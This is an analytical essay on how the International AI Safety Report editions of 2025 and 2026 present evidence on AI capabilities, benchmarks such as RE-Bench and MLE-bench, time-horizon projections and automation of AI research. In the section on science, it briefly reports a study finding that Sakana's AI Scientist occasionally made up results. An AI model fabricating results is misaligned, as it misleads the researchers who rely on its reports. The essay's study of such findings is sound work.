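That evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents seven environments, each an open-ended problem in AI research engineering. In one, the participant tries to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does. In another, the participant tries to repair a language model whose table of word representations the researchers have scrambled. In a third, the participant runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model.

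Every environment comes with a weak starting solution, which scores zero, and a strong reference solution, which scores one. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

Wijk and colleagues then gave the same problems to agents built on public models and compared scores for equal amounts of total time. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

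The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, at much lower cost, and one agent wrote a faster program for a graphics chip than any of the experts did. But extra time helped the agents much less than it helped people. Agents often did best by making many short attempts and keeping the best result, so an agent's eight hours were not necessarily one sustained effort. The experts' 32-hour results also combined separate eight-hour attempts, so part of the human lead at 32 hours comes from picking the best of several tries.

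Bengio summarised the study by writing that carefully tuned agents "performed comparably to humans" on tasks that typically take engineers eight hours. According to the caption of his chart directly below, the experts were ahead at eight hours or more. The two statements are compatible if "comparably" allows for a narrow lead, and *RE-Bench* describes the lead as narrow, but Bengio's sentence alone does not show that the experts were ahead.

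The description of the tasks is less accurate. Eight hours was the experts' time limit, not the time they typically took to finish. The problems were open-ended, so they had no finishing point, and in three-quarters of attempts the experts had not matched the reference solution when their time ran out. Bengio also wrote that agents did better than people on tasks shorter than eight hours and fell behind on longer ones. In fact, everyone worked on the same seven problems and the time allowed varied, as the caption correctly says.

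"Comparable on eight-hour tasks" suggests that an agent could take over a typical day's work from an engineer. *RE-Bench* supports a narrower conclusion about AI research automation, that at the end of 2024 agents were better than experts at making quick improvements on a well-defined problem and worse at using more time. This conclusion is limited to problems that someone else had chosen and on which agents could use a score to check whether they were improving. Newer models have since done better in the same environments.

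### Competitions and harder research tasks

Bengio also cited a test in which a system based on a language model "performed competitively with typical human teams" in real AI engineering competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collected 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An agent had 24 hours and one graphics chip per contest, and the researchers placed its result on the original human leaderboard. Their best agent used o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024.

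The agent beat the median team in 29.4% of contests. A typical team would do so about half the time, so "competitively" is a generous description on this measure. However, the agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of contests, which is within the range expected of a team picked at random, since the bronze cut-off ranges from the top 10% of teams in the largest contests to the top 40% in small ones. Its results were uneven. When it beat the median, it won a medal more than half the time, but in about one attempt in six it failed to submit a valid entry.

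The agent also had more recent technology than many of the human contestants had used, which makes its results look better by comparison. On the other hand, allowing it eight attempts per contest doubled its medal rate to 34.1%. Agents did well when a well-known method was enough, but struggled to find bugs and recover from mistakes.

Chan and colleagues found that none of the three agent designs they tested planned effectively around limits on time and computing power. This weakness is particularly relevant to AI research, because an AI company with thousands of costly experiments to schedule would need an agent that plans better. One agent, based on GPT-4o, won medals in 8.7% of contests with one graphics chip, 10.2% with two and 9.1% with none, differences small enough to be chance. In the logs the researchers read, it had never tried to use the second chip. Later agents won medals more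 often. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven contests, though these came from the easiest of the three difficulty groups in *MLE-bench*.

A third result appears in Bengio's chapter on current capabilities. He wrote that o1 had made some progress, without fully succeeding, on two of seven tasks that reflect the difficult parts of AI research, such as optimising a neural network's code. The model was actually o1-preview. The version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* released with o1-preview attributes the test to METR and calls the progress "non-trivial". It adds that o1-preview did somewhat worse than the best public model, although technical problems with access speed made the comparison imprecise.

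METR similarly reported that neither o1-preview nor a smaller sister model outperformed the best public model it had tested, but that it could not confidently say how capable they might be with better tuning. METR also produced *RE-Bench*, which likewise has seven AI research tasks, so the two results probably overlap and should not count as independent evidence.

On METR's broader set of 77 tasks, Bengio reported that the leading models succeeded almost 40% of the time, about as often as people given 30 minutes per task. That figure was out of date almost immediately. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) for the full o1 model is dated 5 December 2024, the day the report's writing period ended. It includes a METR test in which an early version of o1, choosing among six options at each step, performed about as well as people given two hours per attempt. METR thought the model could do better,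 because around 70% of its failures looked accidental, such as using a tool incorrectly.

### The Chair's note on o3

A larger change came after writing ended but before publication on 29 January, when OpenAI shared early test results for o3, the successor to o1. Bengio added a two-page note about the results before the main findings. The rest of the text stayed the same except for footnotes pointing to the note, including one at the start of "Capabilities in coming years".

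According to the note, o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of them it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. Bengio called its result on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, a breakthrough, and said that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought it out of reach. ARC-AGI requires finding a rule that explains a few examples. Sceptics in the interim report had said that deep learning lacked this kind of abstraction, so the result counted against their view.

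Bengio took the scores as evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". This is more one-sided than the section it updates, because it omits the possibility of slow progress. But he did not withdraw the claim that the evidence supports all three speeds, and "may" leaves room for a slowdown.

The evidence was limited in some respects. The scores came from OpenAI, which built o3, and the note acknowledges that nobody outside the company had information about how the model handled open-ended, real-world work. Part of the improvement over earlier models came from using more computation when answering and from better supporting software. The chart also plots o3 by its announcement date and the other models by their release dates, which makes the latest rise look slightly steeper than it was.

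To Bengio, the results mainly suggested that inference scaling might overcome the limits of earlier models. He cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as a sign that researchers were making inference scaling cheaper.

Bengio also returned to AI research automation in the note, writing that o3 underlined the need to understand better how developers' growing use of AI "may affect the speed of further AI development itself". A model that is much better at programming is likely to be more useful to the people who build models, so the question had become more pressing in the weeks since the writers had called it understudied. The note contained no new evidence on it. None of the o3 scores Bengio presented measured AI research, and OpenAI's test results could not show how much time AI was saving the company's researchers.

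## The October and November 2025 key updates

Bengio introduced the key updates to cover the months between full editions. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025).

In his foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio attributed the new schedule to the speed of the field. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), published the same day, added as a second reason that when people get used to new capabilities so quickly, they find it hard to judge how fast capabilities are growing. In January, reasoning models such as o1 had been a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October millions of people used them every day and thought them unremarkable.

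The updates shortened the time between publications, but their evidence was not much more recent. The latest dated benchmark score in the First Key Update is from August 2025, two months before publication, about the same lag as in the January edition. The update also covers only areas that Bengio chose because especially significant changes had occurred in them, so a topic's absence does not show that nothing had happened there.

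### Benchmark results in 2025

*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains in mathematics, programming and science. The last two rows of this table come from the accompanying article.

| Test | Earlier result | Result by summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, over 2,500 expert-level questions | under 5% (models released in early 2024) | about 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | about 40% (late 2024) | over 60% |
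| International Mathematical Olympiad questions | inconsistent (a year earlier) | gold-medal level, five of six problems |
| Time horizon at a 50% success rate | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | over two hours |
| FrontierMath, problems that take experts hours or days | about 10% (start of 2025) | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | about 75% (December 2024) | 85% |

Some of the starting points are uncertain. The article dates a score of about 5% on Humanity's Last Exam to the start of 2025 rather than to models from early 2024, so the rise took about eight months on one account and a year and a half on the other. FutureHouse, a research organisation that Bengio and colleagues cite, estimated that about 30% of the exam's own chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong, so someone who answered all those questions correctly would still score well below 100% on them.

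The January edition gave a best score of 45% on a subset of SWE-bench for August 2024, which is higher than the 40% the update gives for late 2024. The figures may come from different supporting software or different subsets, so they should not be treated as one trend. The time horizons are more consistent. The update reports a rise from 18 minutes over a year, and the article reports a rise from about 40 minutes between January and August. Both imply a doubling roughly every four months.

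Longer time horizons fit the update's description of AI agents. In late 2024, agents could complete only small tasks in limited demonstrations. A year later, some could plan and carry out tasks with many steps, though not reliably and mostly in controlled settings.

High scores can also reflect memorisation. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, who found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between model outputs and the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test designed to reduce this problem, the best reasoning model, working without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

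Researchers also disagreed about whether reasoning models really reason. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models failed above a certain level of complexity even with enough compute, which suggests that they rely on sophisticated pattern-matching. Bengio and colleagues add that scores can drop by as much as 65% when testers rephrase the questions. But the study they cite for this dates from October 2024, a month after the release of o1-preview, and the January edition had reported a drop of only 17.5% for o1-preview on a similar test. The larger drop probably came from a weaker model, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2025.

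### Better training or larger models

Bengio and colleagues attributed the gains of 2025 primarily to reinforcement learning after pre-training and to inference scaling, whereas earlier gains had come mainly from larger models.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for good answers, which strengthens the approaches that led to them. Developers had used this method for years to make models follow instructions and converse naturally. Newer versions reward correct solutions to problems such as mathematical proofs or multi-part scientific questions, and do not need larger new datasets.

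The update does not break down how much each method contributed. It attributes the advances "primarily" to the new techniques in its introduction, but "in significant part" in its main text. Separating the causes would be difficult because pre-training also grew. According to Epoch AI's data, the four largest training runs on record all produced models published in 2025. Better pre-training methods also let models handle longer documents and conversations.

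If the attribution is even roughly right, a forecast of capabilities based only on training compute would have missed much of the year's progress. Adding algorithmic efficiency to the forecast would not fully fix this, because the report's estimate of efficiency growth is based on how well models predict text. METR (2025) points out that this measure does not capture improvements in post-training, the stage that produces reasoning models.

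The physical limits on training runs also become less informative. A shortage of power at one site could stop a company from carrying out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, but it would not stop researchers from finding a better way to train a smaller model. But a new technique can also produce a burst of progress that fades once developers use up the easy gains, and inference scaling has diminishing returns, as the January edition described.

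In the article, Bengio and colleagues were more optimistic about further progress. Because the gains had come mostly without larger training runs, they wrote, developers probably have other clever techniques left to discover, and capabilities are "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". A large gain from a method that was new a year earlier makes it less plausible that researchers already know all the good methods. But one success does not show how often such methods turn up, and they describe the gains as mainly in fields where answers are easy to check.

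This forecast appears only in the article, an opinion piece by three people. The First Key Update does not forecast the pace of progress, project compute, or return to the three speeds of the earlier editions. Bengio and colleagues left open whether the flaws of reasoning models will limit the models' usefulness and when, if ever, new techniques will fix those flaws.

### Programming and office work

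The update's best evidence on practical usefulness comes from programming. This evidence is also relevant to AI research automation because, according to the interviews cited in the January edition, engineering takes up the most time in AI research.

AI assistance with programming had become common. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that US open-source contributors produced in 2024. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. But 47% of respondents said they somewhat or highly mistrusted the tools, and most did not use the more autonomous ones.

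It was less clear whether the tools saved time. In field experiments at large companies, Cui and colleagues found that developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained most. But in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in projects on which they had an average of five years' experience, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which means developers finished about 16% fewer tasks per hour, compared with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found.

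Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers who know a large codebase well may be faster making a change themselves than coordinating with an AI assistant. Researchers at AI companies are often in the same position, so the slowdown may be more relevant to AI research than the gain among less experienced programmers. However, the trial had only 16 developers, and AI companies can use newer models internally than those developers had.

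The slowdown may also have been short-lived. METR (2026), which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Even so, METR (2026) wrote in a later progress report that the new data suggest that more recent models speed developers up.

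Time per task also doesn't measure the quality of the code. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated code ran at least three times slower than human solutions and used far more memory, and another in which it was often more complex and harder to maintain. The first study dates from early 2024, so newer models may do better. Several authors also warned of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but require more maintenance later. If they are right, a study that measures only the time taken to finish a task will overstate the benefit.

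Results were weaker still on realistic office work:

| Test | Best result |
|---|---|
| Simulated customer service, which experts judged realistic in 90% of cases | under 40% of tasks |
| A simulated small software firm with 175 tasks | 30% of tasks |
| Open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip | 12% success |

One reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that AI systems cannot build up knowledge of an organisation or adapt to the people they work with as a colleague does. They also cite a study of businesses in which only 5% of specialised generative AI systems, and 40% of general-purpose language models, reached regular use. These results show a large gap between benchmarks and real work in 2025, but each comes from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the gap was closing.

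### Science and AI research

The First Key Update also reports that scientists were using AI more. Kobak and colleagues looked for words typical of AI writing in 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024, and 40% in some fields. This is evidence that scientists use AI for writing, which is a small part of research. Pang and colleagues reviewed 153 papers in human-computer interaction and found broader uses, including understanding earlier work, generating ideas and analysing data. Other studies describe AI systems that help design experiments and write laboratory protocols in genetics, chemistry and biomedicine.

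Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI still complemented human researchers rather than replacing them. They relied on two studies. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the AI Scientist, an autonomous research system from the company Sakana, and found that it wrote shallow literature reviews, failed at many of its experiments and occasionally made up results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had people carry out research ideas from both AI systems and humans, and the human ideas scored higher.

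These two computer science studies come closer than anything else in the update to testing AI research automation. Beel's group tried the system on a machine learning problem, and the ideas in the other study were for research on language models. However, Bengio and colleagues present the studies as evidence about science in general and do not relate them to the speed of AI progress.

The assessment in the chapter on biological risk seems more positive. It reports that AI "co-scientists" can in some cases handle steps such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, which had taken teams of experts weeks or months. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion, because a system can do one step very quickly and still be unable to run a whole project.

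Only two remarks in the update directly concern AI research. Bengio and colleagues write that progress in mathematical reasoning deserves attention partly because it helps with other work, including "AI research itself". They cite a survey of reasoning models and a position paper on formal mathematics to support this, but no measurement. They also give Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as an example of researchers using AI to optimise algorithms, but do not say whether any of those algorithms were used to build new models.

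The update does not describe a feedback loop or estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. It also leaves out *RE-Bench* and *MLE-bench*, which the January edition relied on.

### Company safety frameworks and a forecast in the references

The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is about safeguards, and it discusses the pace of progress mainly as an obstacle to testing them. It says that companies develop and release models so quickly that it is hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

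The update comes closest to AI research automation in a passage on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will test and control their most capable models. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger protections. Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and "autonomous behaviour". They do not mention that this last category can include automated AI research. Their source for the list is *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum counts a system that fully automates AI research as an autonomous behaviour threat because rapid self-improvement could leave less time to deal with other risks.

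METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the three most common threats in the policies of 12 companies. Six of the companies cover it directly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model crosses OpenAI's highest threshold if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. These definitions are much more specific than anything about AI research automation in the two key updates.

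The Second Key Update also cites a forecast of the feedback loop, a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. It cites the study only to describe what the frameworks contain and does not report the results. The study asked 8 people with experience of AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting other events, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. To count, effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At the January edition's growth rates, that would be about a three-million-fold increase.

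The AI experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. High scores on *RE-Bench* would have given both groups little new information, because many participants already expected AI to master its day-long tasks by 2027. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently.

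## The February 2026 edition

The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues replaced the three undefined speeds of the earlier editions with four scenarios in "Capabilities by 2030", the report's 12-page section on the pace of progress. AI progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate. They considered all four scenarios plausible, but gave no probabilities and found "little expert consensus" on which was most likely.

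The February 2026 edition is less neutral in other passages. Its introduction says that most experts expect AI to keep improving, and the report describes the developments of 2025 as largely consistent with rapid progress.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, developed the scenarios for the OECD, with input from the report's writers.

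| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could produce it | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Scaling and reasoning training stop paying off, compute or investment falls short, or no major new method appears | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer and correct some of their own mistakes | Existing methods generalise poorly, investors see lower returns, and hardware, data or energy runs short | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
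| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome weaknesses such as the inability to learn on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own plans | Scaling continues or speeds up, with major new algorithms and growing help from AI coding assistants | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

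Even the third scenario involves a great deal of change, because it assumes as much progress between 2025 and 2030 as between 2020 and 2025. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. AI would reach 3 or 4 if progress continued, and 5 on all but the two physical abilities if it accelerated.

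The case for a stall rests partly on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. Its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued it, and Bengio and colleagues took this as a sign that further scaling may not bring proportionate economic value. GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, and Hobbs and colleagues reported that users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. But GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. On questions from a US mathematics competition for school students, GPT-5 scored 99.6%, while GPT-4o scored 42%. Training larger models may have become poor value, but capabilities were still rising quickly in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues also thought it likely that developers would find at least some useful new algorithms by 2030, which counts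 against a complete stall.

A slowdown could come from the training of reasoning models. Developers were increasing the compute they used for this about tenfold a year, which was possible because it began as a small part of all training compute. Hobbs and colleagues cited an estimate that it would approach the total in 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Gains from reasoning training also seem to transfer to other subjects less well than gains from pre-training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that wider testing is needed to show whether the techniques help with, for example, legal reasoning.

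In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mention only AI speeding up AI research as a cause of acceleration, though faster scaling or a major new algorithm could also contribute. They also left out two more extreme variants from the OECD paper, one in which AI matches people at physical tasks too and another in which it surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

The four scenarios are not a complete list. Progress could, for example, be rapid until 2027 and then stop.

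### Whom the OECD asked

Hobbs and colleagues combined a literature review, trend extrapolation and interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics. They asked each expert eight open questions, including what level of performance to expect by 2030, what the best systems would still be unable to do, and when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance with little or no human input. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

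Seven of the nine experts were already part of the International AI Safety Report. One was Bengio, and six were his senior advisers: Álvaro Soto, Fredrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell and Susan Leavy. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which supplies part of the report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had no such connection. The scenarios may still be sensible, but they are not an independent second opinion from the OECD.

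The performance the experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, slower progress and continued progress. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030, while others doubted this would happen even within decades. The experts had little confidence in their predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities.

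Bengio and colleagues did not mention that the interviewed experts' expectations fell in the middle of the range. Mentioning it would have helped governments, because a list of four plausible scenarios gives them no more reason to prepare for continued progress than for a stall. Nine interviews are too few to establish what the field believes, but they suggest these experts thought the two extremes were less likely.

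### What the Forecasting Research Institute contributed

The edition also draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues did not say how many people took part or how the Institute chose them.

The report used three of the panel's results. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly solve 55% of problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2027, and the same chance that it would solve 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance to keep the use of self-driving vehicles limited in 2030.

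The mathematics forecast is the only one of the three about what AI will be able to do. The best systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. A rise from 25% to 55% by 2027 would mean gaining about 15 percentage points a year, slower than the previous gain of 23 points in about a year. The remaining problems are harder, so a slower rise in scores does not necessarily mean the experts expected capabilities to improve more slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problems in the forecast "undergraduate-level", but they also say that half of FrontierMath requires graduate-level knowledge and another quarter can take top mathematicians hours or days.

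### How the time-horizon study works

Bengio and colleagues relied on a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues to forecast practical work. The study uses 170 tasks in software engineering and research, ranging from bug fixes that take a human professional minutes to new features that take days. AI systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so the time horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

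The time horizon at a 50% success rate grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. These figures are consistent, since six years at that rate contain a little over ten doublings, enough to turn seven seconds into about 2.5 hours.

Bengio and colleagues based their projections on an 80% success rate. They put the horizon at that rate at about 30 minutes, slightly longer than the figure in their section on current capabilities.

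Choosing a different success rate shifts the projected curve in time without changing its shape. The 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon, or a little over two doublings. If both keep doubling every seven months, AI will reach any given task length at an 80% success rate about 16 months after reaching it at 50%. A stricter standard, such as 99%, would take longer still.

Hobbs and colleagues also reported doubling times for other fields. Horizons were doubling every 2.5 months for science questions, 2.9 months for competition mathematics, four months for computer use and 20 months for autonomous driving. Some started from a very low level. In computer use, for example, systems completed tasks of less than two minutes half the time. The researchers had less data for these fields than for software, so the rates are less certain. Bengio and colleagues described projections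 outside software as scarce and did not use them.

### From half an hour to several days

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The table shows the calculation, which starts from 30-minute tasks at the end of 2025.

| End of year | Doublings since 2025 | Horizon at 80% success | Eight-hour working days |
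|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.7 | 1.6 hours | 0.2 |
| 2027 | 3.4 | 5.4 hours | 0.7 |
| 2028 | 5.1 | 18 hours | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 6.9 | 58 hours | 7 |
| 2030 | 8.6 | 190 hours | 24 |

"Several hours" fits 2027, and "several days" fits the beginning of 2030. By the end of 2030 the horizon would be 24 working days, or more than a month of full-time work, so "several days" is cautious if it refers to the whole year.

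The result also depends on which part of the trend one extends. The horizons in the First Key Update imply a doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach 32 hours, or four working days, by the end of 2027. Bengio and colleagues used the slower six-year average. That average is less sensitive to one unusually good year, but it would underestimate progress if the trend has sped up.

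Hobbs and colleagues extended the same trend differently for each scenario, using a 50% success rate:

| Scenario | Assumption | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over a month |

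The 24 days in the projection are 24-hour days. The third horizon comes from eight doublings of 137 minutes, which gives about 585 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days. Someone who read "24 days" as working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three. The one-month cut-off is also measured in round-the-clock time, so its 43,830 minutes equal more than four months of full-time work. The starting point is given as 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The 217 is probably a mistake, since two hours and 17 minutes is 137 minutes.

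The acceleration scenario is particularly sensitive to the assumed rate of acceleration. If doublings start at seven months and each takes 10% less time than the last, all future doublings take at most 70 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in about 2031. This follows from the formula and isn't a realistic forecast. Hobbs and colleagues stopped the curve at one month because they thought the measure would no longer be useful beyond that. They called the 10% "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and by 2037 with no acceleration.

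### Why long tasks still counted as infeasible

In the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". This statement is about the systems of late 2025, so it is consistent with their projection about later ones. Systems that succeeded half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. AI agents lost track of their progress, and even a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task.

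The edition uses "reliable" in two senses. In the list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour programming tasks, meaning that the agents succeed 80% of the time. But in the section on future capabilities, they judged that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings. By that standard, the automation projected for 2030 would not be reliable either, because AI would still fail at one in five of the multi-day projects. Bengio and colleagues thought that reaching a professional success rate might require further innovation.

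The test tasks also leave out the limited resources, incomplete information and coordination between several agents that real work involves. The models did worse on design decisions and on changes that affect many files. A horizon of several days on such tasks might therefore correspond to a shorter one in a real company, though Bengio and colleagues gave no estimate of the difference.

### Compute, algorithms, data, power and money

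Longer time horizons depend on continued growth in what goes into AI. Bengio and colleagues updated most of these figures.

| Input | Recent level or growth | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x a year | about 3,000 times the 2025 level by 2030 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2x to 6x a year | uncertain, especially after 2030 |
| Training data | 2.5x a year | text running short, other sources available |
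| Power | planned sites of 1.2 to over 2 gigawatts | 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030 |
| Cost of the largest run | about $500 million | $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation |

The edition has three projections for training compute, and one does not fit the others. The first is a 3,000-fold increase, which roughly matches five years of fivefold annual growth (3,125-fold). The largest training runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations by 2025, so this increase implies at least 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. The technical supplement projects a similar figure of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. But the summary at the start of the section says that compute could grow only "125-fold by 2030", which equals three years of fivefold growth, and gives no starting year. A reader who counted from 2025 would underestimate the projection by a factor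 of 24.

The projection for algorithmic efficiency has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues told policymakers that if efficiency keeps growing at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper bound is sixfold a year, or about 1,300-fold over four years. A 10-fold to 100-fold gain over that period requires only 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold growth a year. If they meant the upper bound, they should have given a much stronger warning to regulators, who may use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

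The supply of text looked tighter than before. The February 2026 edition put high-quality public text at about 10¹³ tokens, and some models were already training on datasets approaching that size. If datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 10¹⁵ tokens in 2030. Images could supply up to 10¹⁵ tokens and video up to ten times as many, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, so developers would need better ways to train models on it. Models can also write their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In subjects without such checks, errors can build up as models train on the output of earlier models.

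The estimate of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030 is well above the 1 to 5 gigawatts in the January 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues thought the United States was probably building enough power infrastructure for runs of about 10 gigawatts, and concluded that energy was unlikely to prevent scaling before the end of the decade. Their range extends above 10 gigawatts, so this conclusion holds only if demand stays in the lower or middle part of the range. The panel's forecast of 7.4% of US electricity would be about 35 gigawatts at current consumption. That would be enough for even the largest run, but AI companies would also need power for their other work.

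Money was the least certain input. Companies had announced investments including $65 billion by Meta and $500 billion by OpenAI. Hobbs and colleagues reported that the cost of compute for the largest runs had been growing 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a $500 million run would grow to about $86 billion in 2030. But if compute grew fivefold a year and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, costs would rise about 3.8-fold a year, and the largest run of 2030 would cost about $420 billion. Bengio and colleagues called the investments a bet on uncertain returns, because many businesses were struggling to use AI successfully. If investors lost confidence, further progress would depend more on better algorithms.

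### How developers were using AI in AI research

Automating AI research could bring better algorithms sooner. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI developers now routinely used AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. They gave no figures for how much of this work AI did. Hobbs and colleagues added that AI systems had autonomously found better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. Their sources for this were Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were describing their own products.

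Bengio and colleagues discuss the productivity evidence in the section on current capabilities, and call it "inconclusive" in the heading. They contrast the many studies that had found that AI helps people work faster with Becker and colleagues' finding that it slowed down experienced programmers, who believed it was making them more productive. This summary is accurate but omits that Becker and colleagues' trial was small.

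Hobbs and colleagues discussed the trial alongside the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, which had found gains, and another trial in which AI improved completion times by 30% without making the code worse. They described the participants in the trial that found a slowdown as "experienced AI developers", but the participants were open-source programmers, so the trial did not directly measure the speed of AI research.

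None of this evidence appears in the passage on AI research automation itself. Bengio and colleagues relied there on one forecast and one benchmark.

### The forecast and the benchmark

The forecast comes from METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would triple in speed. Bengio and colleagues reported both groups' median answers correctly, but didn't mention how few people took part or how cautious METR was about the results.

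They also wrote that the forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is true only of the superforecasters, whose median rose from 8%. The AI experts' median stayed close to 20%, so the two groups disagreed much less under that assumption. The superforecasters may have been more sceptical mainly about whether AI would reach that level, rather than about what would happen if it did. With such small groups, though, the result could be chance.

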